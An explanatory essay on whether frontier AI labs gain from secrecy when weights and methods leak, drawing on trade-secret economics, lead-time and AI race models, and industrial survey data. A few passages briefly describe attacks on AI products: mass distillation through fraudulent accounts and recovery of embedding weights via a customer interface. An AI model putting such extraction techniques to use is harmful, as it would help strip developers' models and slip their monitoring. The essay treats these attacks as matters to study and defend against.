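# Is secrecy at frontier AI labs worth it if weights and methods leak anyway?

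## What AI developers keep secret and how it gets out

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They sell the use of these models through apps and online interfaces, but they do not publish the models themselves and disclose little about how they build them. Secrets still get out through hackers who have broken into developers' systems, employees who change jobs or talk to friends at other companies, and rivals who train cheaper models on the answers of expensive ones. The secrecy also keeps independent researchers, auditors and officials from examining systems that could do serious harm. This is hard to justify if competitors and foreign governments get the secrets anyway, but easier if leaks come late or reach only one rival.

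Informed people disagree about how much there is to protect. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, regard the unreleased models inside private labs as the greatest technological advantage the United States has. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a 2026 post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck doubted that the companies have "that much secret sauce". As evidence, Buck noted that open-weight models, which anyone may download, trail closed ones by a modest margin even though their makers have less computing power and worse data. Buck guessed that a job inside a frontier company would teach an outside researcher about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future.

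That estimate covers only information that helps with safety research, for someone who already hears a good deal of industry gossip. A competitor looking for training recipes might gain more. Buck also conceded that open-weight developers probably relied heavily on distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Their models may therefore be closer to the frontier than their own techniques would have brought them.

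### Weights and methods

A language model's weights are the numbers it uses in the long series of calculations that turns its input into text. A training process running on thousands of specialised chips adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training text well. The resulting file is terabytes in size for a frontier model, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model.

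RAND, an American research organisation, explained in a 2024 report on protecting model weights why someone would steal them. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while RAND estimated that running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. Besides the weights, a thief needs only hardware and the architecture (the layout of the network the weights fit into), and may be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves. The stolen copy then runs without the developer's monitoring or restrictions.

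Methods are the techniques and know-how a developer uses to build its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND report, calls them algorithmic insights and includes anything new that materially improves how well or how cheaply an AI system works. Some apply before or during training, such as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), better ways of cleaning data, and scaling laws, which predict how a model improves with more data and computing power. Others apply after the main training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model towards the kinds of answers people prefer, and other techniques make a finished model cheaper to run. The definition excludes weights, raw data, chips and textbook knowledge.

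Trade secret law can protect nearly any information that a firm treats as secret and that has commercial value because it is secret, as Hattingh (2025) explains in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*. Training data can qualify, and so can knowledge of what does not work, since that knowledge would spare a rival the failed experiments. Even the fact that a developer is pursuing a certain capability may qualify.

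A thief who takes weights has a working model at once and can adapt it with further training, but it remains one model and loses value as better ones appear. A stolen method doesn't yield a model, but it improves every model the thief trains afterwards if the thief has the chips, data and skilled staff to apply it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rival that obtained the technique before its inventors published it could have made each of its later language models far more usable.

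A rival could gain a lot from stolen methods. According to the same report, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a rival two years behind in methods needs roughly eight times as much computing power for the same result. One theft would rarely close the whole gap, since two years of progress consist of many separate techniques. Someone who obtains a model's weights can also learn some of the methods used to produce them.

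### Why methods leak more easily than weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that determine how exposed a method is: size, access, medium and observability. Size matters because a tuning trick can be explained in a few sentences and remembered by one person, while a complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Access is the number of people who need the method for their work, and it grows whenever a technique moves from a small research group to the engineers who apply it. The medium matters because a recipe may exist at once as code, slides, chat messages and memory, each of which can be stolen in a different way. Observability is how well outsiders can detect the method from the product. A subtle training trick may leave no visible sign, but competitors could see the idea of a reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length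 before answering, as soon as such a model went on sale.

Transferability and shelf life have more to do with how much a thief would gain. A transferable method works across different models and chips. A method's shelf life ends when a better technique replaces it or someone else finds it independently, which may take weeks or years.

Weights are easier to defend than methods. Their size makes it possible to notice or block a copy on its way out, and most employees can use a model without being able to read the file. Methods have neither protection, and the valuable ones are no harder to steal than the rest. The transformer's attention mechanism, one of the most important ideas in the field, is simple enough to leak in a casual conversation at a party. RAND judged in 2024 that a model's architecture is harder to protect than its weights because it is much less information and many more people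 need to know it. A developer may therefore lose its methods within months even if it keeps its weights secure for years.

### Closure and security

Closure is a developer's choice not to publish its weights, its methods, or both. Makers of open-weight models, for example, publish their weights but, as Buck observes, still hide details such as the mix of data they trained on. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites multiple accounts that frontier labs also keep some of their safety research internal.

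Security here means the measures that stop others from taking what closure withholds. Specialists use the word more broadly. *AI Integrity*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes confidentiality, which keeps information secret and is what closure depends on, from integrity, which keeps information uncorrupted, and availability, which keeps systems running.

A lab can keep its work from the public and still guard it badly. Delaney and Acharya report that in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models. In July 2025 a staff member of the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally exposed access to at least 52 internal models of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Google stated that its protection of Gemini 2.5 was in line with the second of RAND's five security levels, which should stop opportunistic professional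 hackers but offers little assurance against organised crime or an intelligence service.

Closure takes a developer little effort and burdens the outsiders who want to examine its models, while security costs the developer money and slows its own researchers. A company that does what is convenient will therefore tend to choose plenty of closure and not much security. This keeps its secrets from academics, auditors and journalists, who would not steal them, but does less to protect them from thieves.

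### The ways out

A leak occurs when withheld weights, methods or capabilities reach outsiders, whether by theft, accident, hiring or copying. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 techniques that an adversary might use, from phishing emails to armed break-ins. Most of them follow one of a few routes, and a secret can also lose its value without an adversary.

- Theft from outside: An intruder breaks into the network, steals a password, bugs a meeting room or tampers with software on which the developer relies. An intruder who wants weights must also move terabytes of data out unnoticed.
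- Insiders: An employee with legitimate access passes on files or knowledge for money, out of conviction or under threat. A foreign intelligence service may also train its own agent to win a job at the lab.
- Hiring: A researcher who joins or founds a competitor brings along years of knowledge, and may not recognise which parts of it were proprietary.
- Talk and publication: AI research has an open culture, and people let things slip in conference talks and over dinner. Buck reports that researchers occasionally volunteer what seem to be important company secrets, and that good gossip about one company often comes from friends at another.
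- Inference from the product: Benchmark results and response times give clues to a model's design. Researchers have even recovered a small part of the weights of OpenAI models, the embedding matrices, through the ordinary customer interface.
- Distillation: A rival puts a great many questions to a stronger model and trains its own on the answers. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.
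- Independent rediscovery: Other researchers reach the same result by their own work. According to Buck, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which show how to divide a computing budget between model size and training data, before Google's DeepMind published them.

The 20 specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about routes that involve people. They judged several of the possible routes, including former employees and carelessly exposed passwords, to be feasible even for an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000. These are judgements rather than counts of incidents. Most of the specialists were security professionals and only one specialised in AI research, so their views are a better guide to how secrets escape than to how much a rival could do with them.

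Selling access to a model exposes it to inference and distillation. Tighter internal security does not prevent either, although a developer can limit what its interface reveals and close suspicious accounts. In rediscovery, nothing passes from the developer to the rival, so it is not a leak and security cannot slow it. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) explains that rediscovery tends to get easier because, once a developer has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it falls as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. Developers may not know whether rivals have already found their methods. OpenAI kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months, and Buck has heard that the company wrongly assumed its competitors already knew the approach.

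### What closure is for

The damage a leak does depends on why the developer or its government wanted secrecy. One reason is commercial advantage. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model does not want to give it to competitors, and this motive grows stronger as models become useful for AI research. Delaney and Acharya expect companies to keep some of their best systems for internal use, since selling them would give rivals the same tools.

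Developers also use secrecy to keep dangerous abilities from the many people who might misuse them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reported that in the spring of 2026 Anthropic did not release its Mythos model widely, and used it with partners to find and fix security vulnerabilities. Restrictions like this delay the spread of dangerous abilities. Sytsma's economic model implies that measures which raise the cost of acquiring a capability give governments a limited time, which they should use to develop safeguards and defences that will still work once the models have spread.

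Secrecy may also be a way to hold back a rival state. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the secrets of artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work) would within a few years become the most important defence secrets of the United States. He also recalled that when physicists proposed withholding their results on nuclear fission so that Nazi Germany could not use them, Niels Bohr objected, insisting that "secrecy must never be introduced into physics".

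### Leaks to one party and general release

When somebody posts a model's weights on a public website, anyone with the hardware can run the model, and nobody can recall the copies. Secrecy can no longer serve any of its three purposes for that model. RAND notes that guarding particular copies has no value once a model is public. It counts at least one leading model that had leaked permanently by 2024, and perhaps a second.

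Theft by a single intelligence service defeats the aim of holding that state back, at least for the stolen model, but it does not give the weights to criminals, other governments or the developer's domestic competitors. The thief also has reasons to keep the file secret, since publishing it would expose the break-in and give away the advantage. Keeping weights closed can therefore still limit misuse by many others after it has failed against the state that developers feared most. The commercial damage depends on whether the thief sells a competing product.

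A leak to one party can still spread to others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief who lacks the means to use a stolen method may sell it to someone better equipped. When an open-weight developer distills a closed model, whatever abilities its own model picks up become available to everyone once it publishes the weights.

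## How economic theory values a secret that will leak

A company can profit from a secret it expects to lose, as long as it keeps it long enough. Economists who study trade secrets have worked out why firms take this risk and how much they should spend to delay the loss. Their examples are chemical plants, textile mills and steelworks, but an AI developer faces the same choice when it decides what to withhold and how well to guard it.

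### Why a firm may prefer a secret to a patent

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for a fixed term in return for publishing how it works. Trade secret law offers much less. The owner can sue a thief, or a former employee who breaks a promise of confidentiality, but not a competitor who takes the product apart and works out the secret. In a 1974 ruling that Hall, Helmers and colleagues (2013) quote, the US Supreme Court therefore thought it most unlikely that an inventor who could get a patent would rely on secrecy.

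*Some Economics of Trade Secret Law* (Friedman, Landes and Posner, 1991) argues that the Court was wrong. An invention of modest value may not justify the fixed cost of a patent application, and guarding it is cheap because few people will try to steal it. Secrecy can also be better for a very good invention, because it offers a longer monopoly if rivals would need much longer than the patent term to discover it. It also suits an inventor whose idea the patent office rejects as obvious. The inventor gains little if the office was right and a rival finds the same thing a year later, but earns roughly what a patent would have brought if nobody finds it for many years.

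The reward for secrecy thus depends on how long rivals need to find the secret on their own. According to the chapter *How trade secrecy law generates innovative know-how*, a trade secret amounts to a right to lead time. If someone steals it, compensation should be based on the time an ordinary engineer would have needed to work it out honestly. A secret that rivals could have worked out in a month is worth a month's lead, even if its owner spent years on it.

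### What it is worth to prevent theft

Friedman and colleagues also modelled how much a firm should spend on protection. Let L be the firm's loss if the secret gets out. Theft occurs with probability p, which falls as the firm spends more (x) on preventing it. Accidents and reverse engineering reveal the secret with probability q, which falls with a separate budget, y. The firm wants to keep the following total as small as possible:

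(p + q − pq) × L + x + y

The bracketed term is the chance that the secret gets out by at least one route. The firm should keep spending more on theft prevention until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by only a dollar. That reduction is proportional to (1 − q), because preventing a theft helps only if the secret would not have escaped anyway.

Suppose that a secret is worth $100 million and that better security would cut the chance of theft by ten percentage points. If theft is the only way the secret can leak, the improvement is worth $10 million. That value falls to $5 million if there is a 50% chance that the secret leaks by accident or through reverse engineering, and to $1 million if that chance is 90%. Likewise, hiding clues that would help rivals reverse-engineer the product is worth more when theft is unlikely. Closing one route is therefore worth little if the secret is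 likely to escape by another.

Protecting a secret also has costs that do not appear in a security budget. Friedman and colleagues discuss a case in which a competitor hired a pilot to photograph a plant that the chemical company du Pont was building. The court held the competitor liable, although the flight was not a trespass. If it had ruled otherwise, companies might have started putting roofs over their building sites. If courts did not enforce promises of confidentiality, employers might split work among more people so that each knew less, or hire less competent relatives because they trusted them. American courts can do little to deter a foreign intelligence service, so an AI developer that fears one must bear more of these costs itself.

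The formula treats the loss as all or nothing and leaves out time. It also counts only the owner's loss, although competitors may put a leaked secret to good use and customers may get lower prices. Friedman and colleagues called their analysis tentative and speculative. Besen and Raskind (1991) found the approach useful but were "less sanguine" that intellectual property law is efficient. They wanted more empirical evidence.

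### How much to disclose and when to share

A firm often has to reveal something about an innovation to profit from it, for example to get a patent or persuade partners to invest. *Little Patents and Big Secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) models a rival that does not know how large the advance is and guesses from what the innovator discloses. Disclosure also makes imitation easier. When legal protection is weak, rivals do not copy small inventions, they copy medium ones much as if they had a licence ("implicit licensing"), and the innovator keeps large ones mainly secret.

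If AI developers behave the same way, they hold back their largest advances, so what they publish is a poor guide to what they have. The result also depends on weak property rights, because a developer that could rely on patents or the courts would have less reason to hide its best work.

Some firms have nevertheless given their methods to direct competitors. Bessen and Nuvolari (2019) explained in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents* why this need not cost them anything. Suppose that an old method makes a product for $10 a unit and a new one for $6, leaving capital costs aside, and that firms with the new method cannot yet supply the whole market. Some buyers still depend on the old producers, so the price stays at $10 or more and each new-method firm earns at least $4 a unit. Now one of these firms cuts its cost to $5 and tells another how. The second firm earns more, but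 the price doesn't change because neither firm can expand its output. The inventor loses nothing and may get a useful idea in return.

Sharing becomes expensive once the new method can supply everyone. Producers using the old method close, the remaining firms undercut one another, and the price falls towards their own cost. A firm's only remaining profit is then its $1 advantage, which it loses by sharing.

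American power looms followed this pattern. From 1817 to about 1833, while power looms still competed with handlooms and imports, mechanics shared many of their best designs freely. The Boston Manufacturing Company made $8,354 from licensing its textile patents between 1817 and 1823, but paid $718,000 in dividends, mostly from weaving cloth. It dropped the licensing programme. After power looms had displaced the alternatives, loom patents rose sharply and free sharing mostly ended. In the American steel industry, engineers from rival mills met often to discuss technical problems and trained one another's staff. The mills shared less from 1877, when their steel had won 57% of the rail market and they restricted their patents to existing producers.

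AI companies also shared a great deal at first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online. Bessen and Nuvolari's model would predict the later turn to secrecy as competition became more direct, though fear of misuse could explain it too.

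They studied three episodes in which firms did share, so their evidence cannot show how often firms in a similar position refused. Their model also assumes many competing firms, and they note that sharing may reduce profits where firms have market power, as the few companies at the AI frontier probably do. Their explanation concerns only profit, but sharing a method that helps people build weapons can do harm even if the inventor loses no money.

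### How long a lead lasts when theft is likely

A small model can add the element of time. It is only an illustration, not taken from any of these papers. One developer has a capability and one rival wants it. The rival may reach it by its own work, at a constant catch-up rate of r per month, or steal what it needs, at a constant theft rate of h per month. The lead ends with whichever happens first. The chance that it has survived for t months is then e^(−(r + h)t), and adding this up over all future months gives the average length of the lead:

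expected lead = 1 / (r + h)

Suppose the rival would need six months on average to catch up by its own work, so r is 1/6, and a successful theft would take 12 months on average, so h is 1/12. The two rates add to 1/4, so the expected lead is four months. If the developer halves the theft rate, the lead grows to 4.8 months. If it prevents theft altogether, the lead is six months.

Six months is therefore the most that security can buy here. Theft costs the developer two months, a third of that maximum, and a third is also the chance that the thief succeeds before the rival's own researchers do. The value of security depends heavily on how hard the secret is to rediscover:

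| Rival's own catch-up takes, on average | Lead if theft takes 12 months on average | Lead if theft rate is halved | Lead without theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.4 months | 2.7 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 4 months | 4.8 months | 6 months |
| 24 months | 8 months | 12 months | 24 months |

Perfect protection against theft delays rivals by little more than two weeks if they would find the technique within three months anyway, and by 16 months if they would need two years. A developer that wants to spend its security budget well should therefore start with the secrets that rivals are least likely to find on their own. These figures don't show how many months of delay would justify the cost.

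Every other way for the capability to leak adds its own rate to the sum. If the rival could also copy the capability by distillation, in 12 months on average, the expected lead in the middle row would fall from four months to three. Stopping theft would then add one month to the lead instead of two.

### Where the simple model goes wrong

Under constant rates, a rival who has worked on a problem for five months is no closer to solving it than one who has just begun, but real research accumulates. If the rival were certain to catch up after exactly six months, the expected lead at the original theft rate would be 4.7 months instead of four, and ending theft would add only 1.3 months. The simple formula therefore overstates the value of security when a rival's progress is predictable.

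The rate of theft is not constant either. An intruder who already has hidden access to the developer's network can take each new model soon after it is finished, while one who has been shut out may need years to get back in. The two rates also affect each other, since stolen notes that fall short of a complete recipe can still speed up the rival's own work. Friedman and colleagues observe that just knowing an invention exists usually makes it cheaper for others to reproduce.

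The model also assumes that the rival can use what it steals at once, but the history of the power loom suggests otherwise. William Gilmour, who designed the loom that came to dominate the American industry, could not get his own machine to work until a weaver with experience of English looms showed him how. Patent licences sold poorly unless they came with access to a skilled machine shop, and even freely available designs spread slowly because few people could build and run the equipment. The economist William Baumol (1991), in *Growth, the Market and Dissemination of Technology*, also considered espionage slow and costly, since spies' reports tend to be incomplete and a usable product takes considerably longer.

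If the rival in the example needed three months to put stolen material to use, the expected lead would be 4.8 months, about the same as if the theft rate were halved. Such a delay protects methods better than weights, because a thief with the right hardware can use weights almost at once.

Frontier developers also have several rivals. Suppose that three rivals each need six months on average to catch up on their own, and that one of them also tries to steal the secret, with the same 12-month average. The first rival would catch up after about 1.7 months on average, and stopping the theft would extend this only to two months. The average lead over the thief, however, would grow from four months to six. Security therefore does more for a government that worries about one particular state than for a company that worries about any competitor.

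### What a lead is for in a race

So far this section has valued a month of lead at whatever the developer can earn in it. Bostrom gives another reason to value it. He argues that if developers of very advanced AI released their code and published their ideas as soon as they had them, they would have the same algorithms and differ mainly in computing power and data, so the race between them would be closer.

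A close race makes it hard to pause for safety work. In Bostrom's example, a system is complete except for the means of controlling it, which will take another six months to design and test. A developer that is far ahead has time to do this work, but one with competitors close behind would lose its lead, perhaps to a less careful team. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. In the example with four months of expected lead, the chance that the lead would last six months is about 22%. Without theft it would be 37%, which is still too low for a developer to plan around.

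Bostrom also gives reasons for openness. Developers can more easily fool themselves about a system's safety than about its abilities, which they test constantly, so outside researchers may contribute more to safety than to performance. Rivals who expect to share in the benefits have less reason to rush. Openness also makes it harder for a small group to monopolise advanced AI, which Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, says many people justifiably fear. Bostrom therefore favours openness about safety techniques and developers' goals, and is more doubtful about openness on code and scientific results.

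Ideas published long before the critical stage would probably have spread by then anyway, so a developer could publish early and stop sharing later. But if it keeps the right to change its mind, nobody can rely on its promise to share. The argument for a long lead assumes that the leader would use the time for safety work, but a company that spent the extra months training a more powerful model would be no safer for being ahead.

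### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

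Each team then picks the safety level that is best for it, given what the others do. Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one of n teams lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises in proportion to 1/μ, and each extra win is worth e times its safety level. But the team also adds a risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when safety equals μ/(en), capped at 1. More teams and more enmity make everyone less careful, while a wider spread of capability makes them more careful because cutting safety is less likely to change who wins.

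Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Situation | Teams know no one's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

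In this table, more knowledge never makes the race safer. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to cut corners, and a leader that sees a competitor close behind must respond. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its margin over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A theft that halves the margin also halves the leader's safety, unless the margin was more than enough for maximum safety.

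The information in the model concerns how capable the teams are, not how they build their systems. The model therefore supports keeping test results quiet as well as guarding methods, which preserves the leader's margin. Armstrong and colleagues add that this kind of secrecy can get in the way of building trust, which is one way to lower enmity. They also found exceptions in which public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, when enmity is low and capability counts for little.

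The percentages depend on an invented scale, so the direction of each effect is more informative than its size. The paper acknowledges that its model gives every team the same enmity, leaves out uncertainty about safety levels and skips the gradual process by which teams might react to one another. The model also ends with the first success, but AI companies release one system after another, and a team that loses this year can win the next round or learn from a competitor's accident.

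### Whether perfect security would make the race worse

All of this suggests that a longer lead is good for safety, but Peter Jordan questioned that assumption in *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, by comparing two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, so hardly anyone would pay for it. Artificial general intelligence would arrive only if a wealthy group funded it as philanthropy. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build it could dominate all the others, so everyone would have an enormous incentive to race. Jordan concluded that each step towards better security might make racing more attractive.

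In the terms of the race model, Jordan's argument is that security raises enmity, because losing becomes worse, but also widens the leader's margin. The effect on the leader's caution depends on which grows faster. If security doubled the margin and left enmity unchanged, the leader could be twice as careful, but if it doubled enmity and widened the margin by only half, the leader would be less careful.

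Jordan raised the main objection himself. If easy theft removed the reason to invest, nobody would be funding frontier models now, since states could almost certainly steal them. Yet OpenAI had raised $40 billion explicitly to build such an AI. A possible explanation, based on the models of leaky secrets, is that a lead of a few months is still worth money, and an intelligence service that steals a model is unlikely to compete for the developer's customers. Investors can therefore expect a return even if they assume a foreign government will get a copy.

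The other extreme is also less stark than it looks, because rivals could still make the same discoveries, so the winner would usually hold a temporary lead instead of permanent control. Jordan's concern becomes serious if the leader could use its AI to speed up its own research and pull ahead faster than rivals could follow. The catch-up rate would then fall as the lead grew, and the first to arrive might stay ahead for good.

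Jordan left out misuse, which he conceded makes the case for security much stronger. He added that if security were obviously poor, companies might decide not to create a dangerous capability because they would expect others to misuse it. But the money already going into models that states could steal gives little reason to expect such restraint.

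## How long company secrets last and what stronger secrecy laws did

The expected lead in the last section was based on invented figures for how quickly a rival could catch up by its own work. Economists have gathered real figures from other industries, mostly by asking research managers how soon competitors learn about new technology and how long they take to copy it. They have also studied what happened to research when changes in American law made secrets easier to keep or made secrecy compulsory.

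### When rivals find out

For *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms. Rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop something new within about 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues noted in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987) that, for new products, the median manager's answer was six to twelve months in nine of Mansfield's ten industries.

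Competitors may therefore learn of a two- or three-year project well before the product goes on sale. They can then start their own version or avoid research that someone else is about to finish. But a rival that knows how a product works still needs time before it can make it, and that time is also part of the inventor's lead.

### How long copying takes

Levin's team sent a questionnaire to senior research managers at American manufacturers in the early 1980s and received 650 replies covering 130 industries. The managers described their industry rather than their own company, so they did not have to reveal anything about their employer. The team asked how long a competitor would need to duplicate an innovation well enough to significantly affect the market. The table shows how many industries had each median answer for innovations without a patent, which relied on secrecy and complexity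 for protection.

| Time a rival would need | Typical product | Major product | Typical process | Major process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 6 months | 18 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 6 months to 1 year | 67 | 22 | 66 | 20 |
| 1 to 3 years | 39 | 89 | 47 | 84 |
| More than 3 years | 5 | 13 | 7 | 19 |
| Timely copying not possible | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

In most industries, competitors could match a typical new product in less than a year and a major one in one to three years. Respondents in 105 of 127 industries put the cost of copying a major unpatented product at more than half of what the innovator had spent on research and development (R&D), and those in another four thought that nobody could copy it in time. The most common answer was that only three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation.

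The managers also rated seven ways of learning about a competitor's technology, not including theft, on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Independent research, which secrecy does little to stop, came first, with 4.8 for processes and 5.0 for products. Taking a product apart scored 4.1 for processes and 4.8 for products. Hiring the innovator's research staff scored about 4 for both, and conversations with its employees scored 3.6.

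### How managers rate secrecy

*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a second survey, conducted in 1994. About half of the eligible industrial research labs in the United States replied, 1,478 in all. The labs gave the percentage of their innovations over the previous three years that each method had effectively protected, rather than rating each method from 1 to 7. The table shows the averages from both surveys.

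| Method of protection | Products, 1980s (1 to 7) | Processes, 1980s (1 to 7) | Products, 1994 | Processes, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 | 51% | 51% |
| Lead time | 5.4 | 5.1 | 53% | 38% |
| Patents (to prevent copying) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 35% | 23% |
| Sales and service | 5.6 | 4.6 | 43% | 31% |
| Manufacturing ability | not asked | not asked | 46% | 43% |

Managers in the earlier survey thought secrecy worked better for processes than for products. A firm wants to advertise a new product and must hand it to customers, who may include competitors, while a new process can stay inside the factory. The managers rated lead time, the advantage of being first, above secrecy for both. Secrecy and lead time overlap, since a firm that keeps a secret well stays ahead for longer.

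By 1994 secrecy had risen to joint first place among methods of protecting products and a clear first place for processes. The 1994 survey and the earlier one used different scales and sampled different firms, so Cohen and colleagues compared only the rankings of the methods, using large firms in the 33 industries that both surveys covered. The number of those industries in which secrecy ranked first or second for protecting products rose from none in the earlier survey to 24 in 1994. For processes, it rose from 12 to 31.

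They did not know the cause, but suggested that fiercer competition might have made firms value their knowledge more, and that a firm can tighten secrecy faster and more cheaply than it can build up manufacturing or a head start. A manager at a maker of communications equipment told them, "One advantage of secrecy is it is cheap." The wording of the questions probably does not explain the result, because Japanese managers who answered the same questions at about the same time rated secrecy the least effective of the main methods.

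These answers have several weaknesses. A rating from 1 to 7 has no fixed meaning, so one manager's 5 may be another's 3. Managers within the same industry disagreed so much about the cost of copying that Levin and colleagues could not reliably tell industries apart, although differences in copying time were clearer. The researchers also drew their sample from publicly traded companies, which left out most start-ups. The 1994 survey used percentages instead of ratings, but these count every innovation equally, even though a lab that protects only a tenth of its inventions by secrecy may earn most of its profit from that tenth.

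Managers can also report only what they know. A firm that lost a design to a spy without noticing would have reported in either survey that secrecy was working well. Answers about how long rivals need are probably less affected, because managers eventually see competing products on the market.

### Why engineers helped their competitors

Mansfield's figures suggest that firms lose their knowledge quickly and get nothing for it. The innovation researcher Eric von Hippel found another possible explanation for these figures in the American steel industry. For *Cooperation Between Rivals*, a chapter of his 1988 book *The Sources of Innovation*, he interviewed managers at minimill firms, which melt scrap steel in electric furnaces instead of making steel from ore. He chose the four largest firms, six others at random, and Quanex, which other firms had named as an exception.

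All ten ordinary firms traded know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. An engineer with a production problem would phone someone he had met at a conference who worked at another company. If the answer was useful but not vital to that company, its engineer would help and expect the same in return. Some firms trained a competitor's workers free of charge or sent staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment. Top managers knew about this and approved. Quanex refused plant visits and traded nothing. It said it had nothing to learn from minimills and competed with makers of specialty steel, among whom secrecy was normal.

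Suppose two firms considering such a trade each have one technique that the other lacks. A technique earns its owner R if both firms have it and R + ΔR if only one does. If they trade, each has two shared techniques and earns 2R. Otherwise each earns R + ΔR, so trading is more profitable when R is greater than ΔR.

If R is $3 million and ΔR is $1 million, for example, each firm earns $6 million by trading and $4 million if both keep their techniques secret. A firm that takes the other's technique and gives nothing back earns $7 million, so each has a reason to cheat. But a firm that cheats would get no help the next time, so regular contact between engineers keeps the exchange going. If ΔR is $5 million, each firm earns $8 million when both keep their techniques secret, which is more than the $6 million from trading.

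Aerospace engineers described the same shift to von Hippel and his students. They exchanged most know-how freely, stopped when their companies were about to compete for an important government contract, and resumed after the award. Keeping a technique exclusive was worth more shortly before a bid, because competitors had no time to work it out for themselves.

Engineers sometimes misjudged the value of the know-how they shared. One minimill could roll a steel shape that no other minimill could make, and it earned an extra $140 a ton for several years, when ordinary wire rod cost minimills about $284 a ton to produce (in 1981). The firm lost this advantage when its production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated its sales department.

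If Mansfield's rapid leaks were partly trades of this kind, they hurt the firms less than they appear to, because each firm was also learning from the others. The evidence for such trading is thin. It consists of the interviews at 11 steel firms, pilot interviews in a few industries, some of which had hardly any trading, and two studies by other researchers that can be read the same way. Still, this explanation fits the reports in the first section of AI researchers who exchange company secrets with friends at other labs. It also implies that such exchanges should become rarer when a technique is hard to rediscover and a few months' advantage is very valuable.

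### What happened when states strengthened secrecy law

American states have changed their trade secret laws at different times, so economists can compare firms or inventors in states that changed the law with those in states that did not. These comparisons don't rely on managers' opinions, but they can only detect effects on recorded outcomes, such as research budgets and patents.

Most states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a 1979 model law with a common definition of trade secrets and common remedies for their theft. Png (2017), in *Law and Innovation*, built an index of how much the act strengthened protection in each state and compared it with companies' R&D spending between 1979 and 1998. Stronger protection was associated with higher spending at larger companies and in high-tech industries. The average pharmaceutical company spent 3.2% more, and the average maker of computers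 and office equipment 3.1% more. Spending on soaps and cleaners or on industrial machinery did not change significantly.

In *Secrecy and Patents*, Png found that the same law was associated with 38.6% fewer patents among manufacturers. A state might have adopted the act because its companies were already turning away from patents, which would exaggerate the law's effect. Png therefore used the adoption of three other uniform laws from the same period to isolate the part of the change in law that was unrelated to patents.

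Since companies were not spending less on research, much of this decline probably consists of inventions they kept secret. *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation* (Ganglmair and Reimers, 2019), another study of the act, supports this reading. It found that stronger protection reduced patenting most for processes, which are harder for outsiders to observe than products. Companies seem to have used the law where secrecy was most likely to succeed, so outsiders could read less about the inventions they also found hardest to observe.

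### Restraining staff from joining competitors

Trade secret law normally punishes employees who take or reveal secrets. Under the "inevitable disclosure" doctrine, a court can also temporarily bar someone from starting a new job, on the grounds that they could not do it without using their old employer's secrets. In the leading case, William Redmond, a manager of sports drinks at PepsiCo, accepted a job with a competitor, Quaker, in 1994. No contract barred him from working for a competitor, and he had promised Quaker not to disclose other companies' secrets, but a court kept him out of the new job until May 1995.

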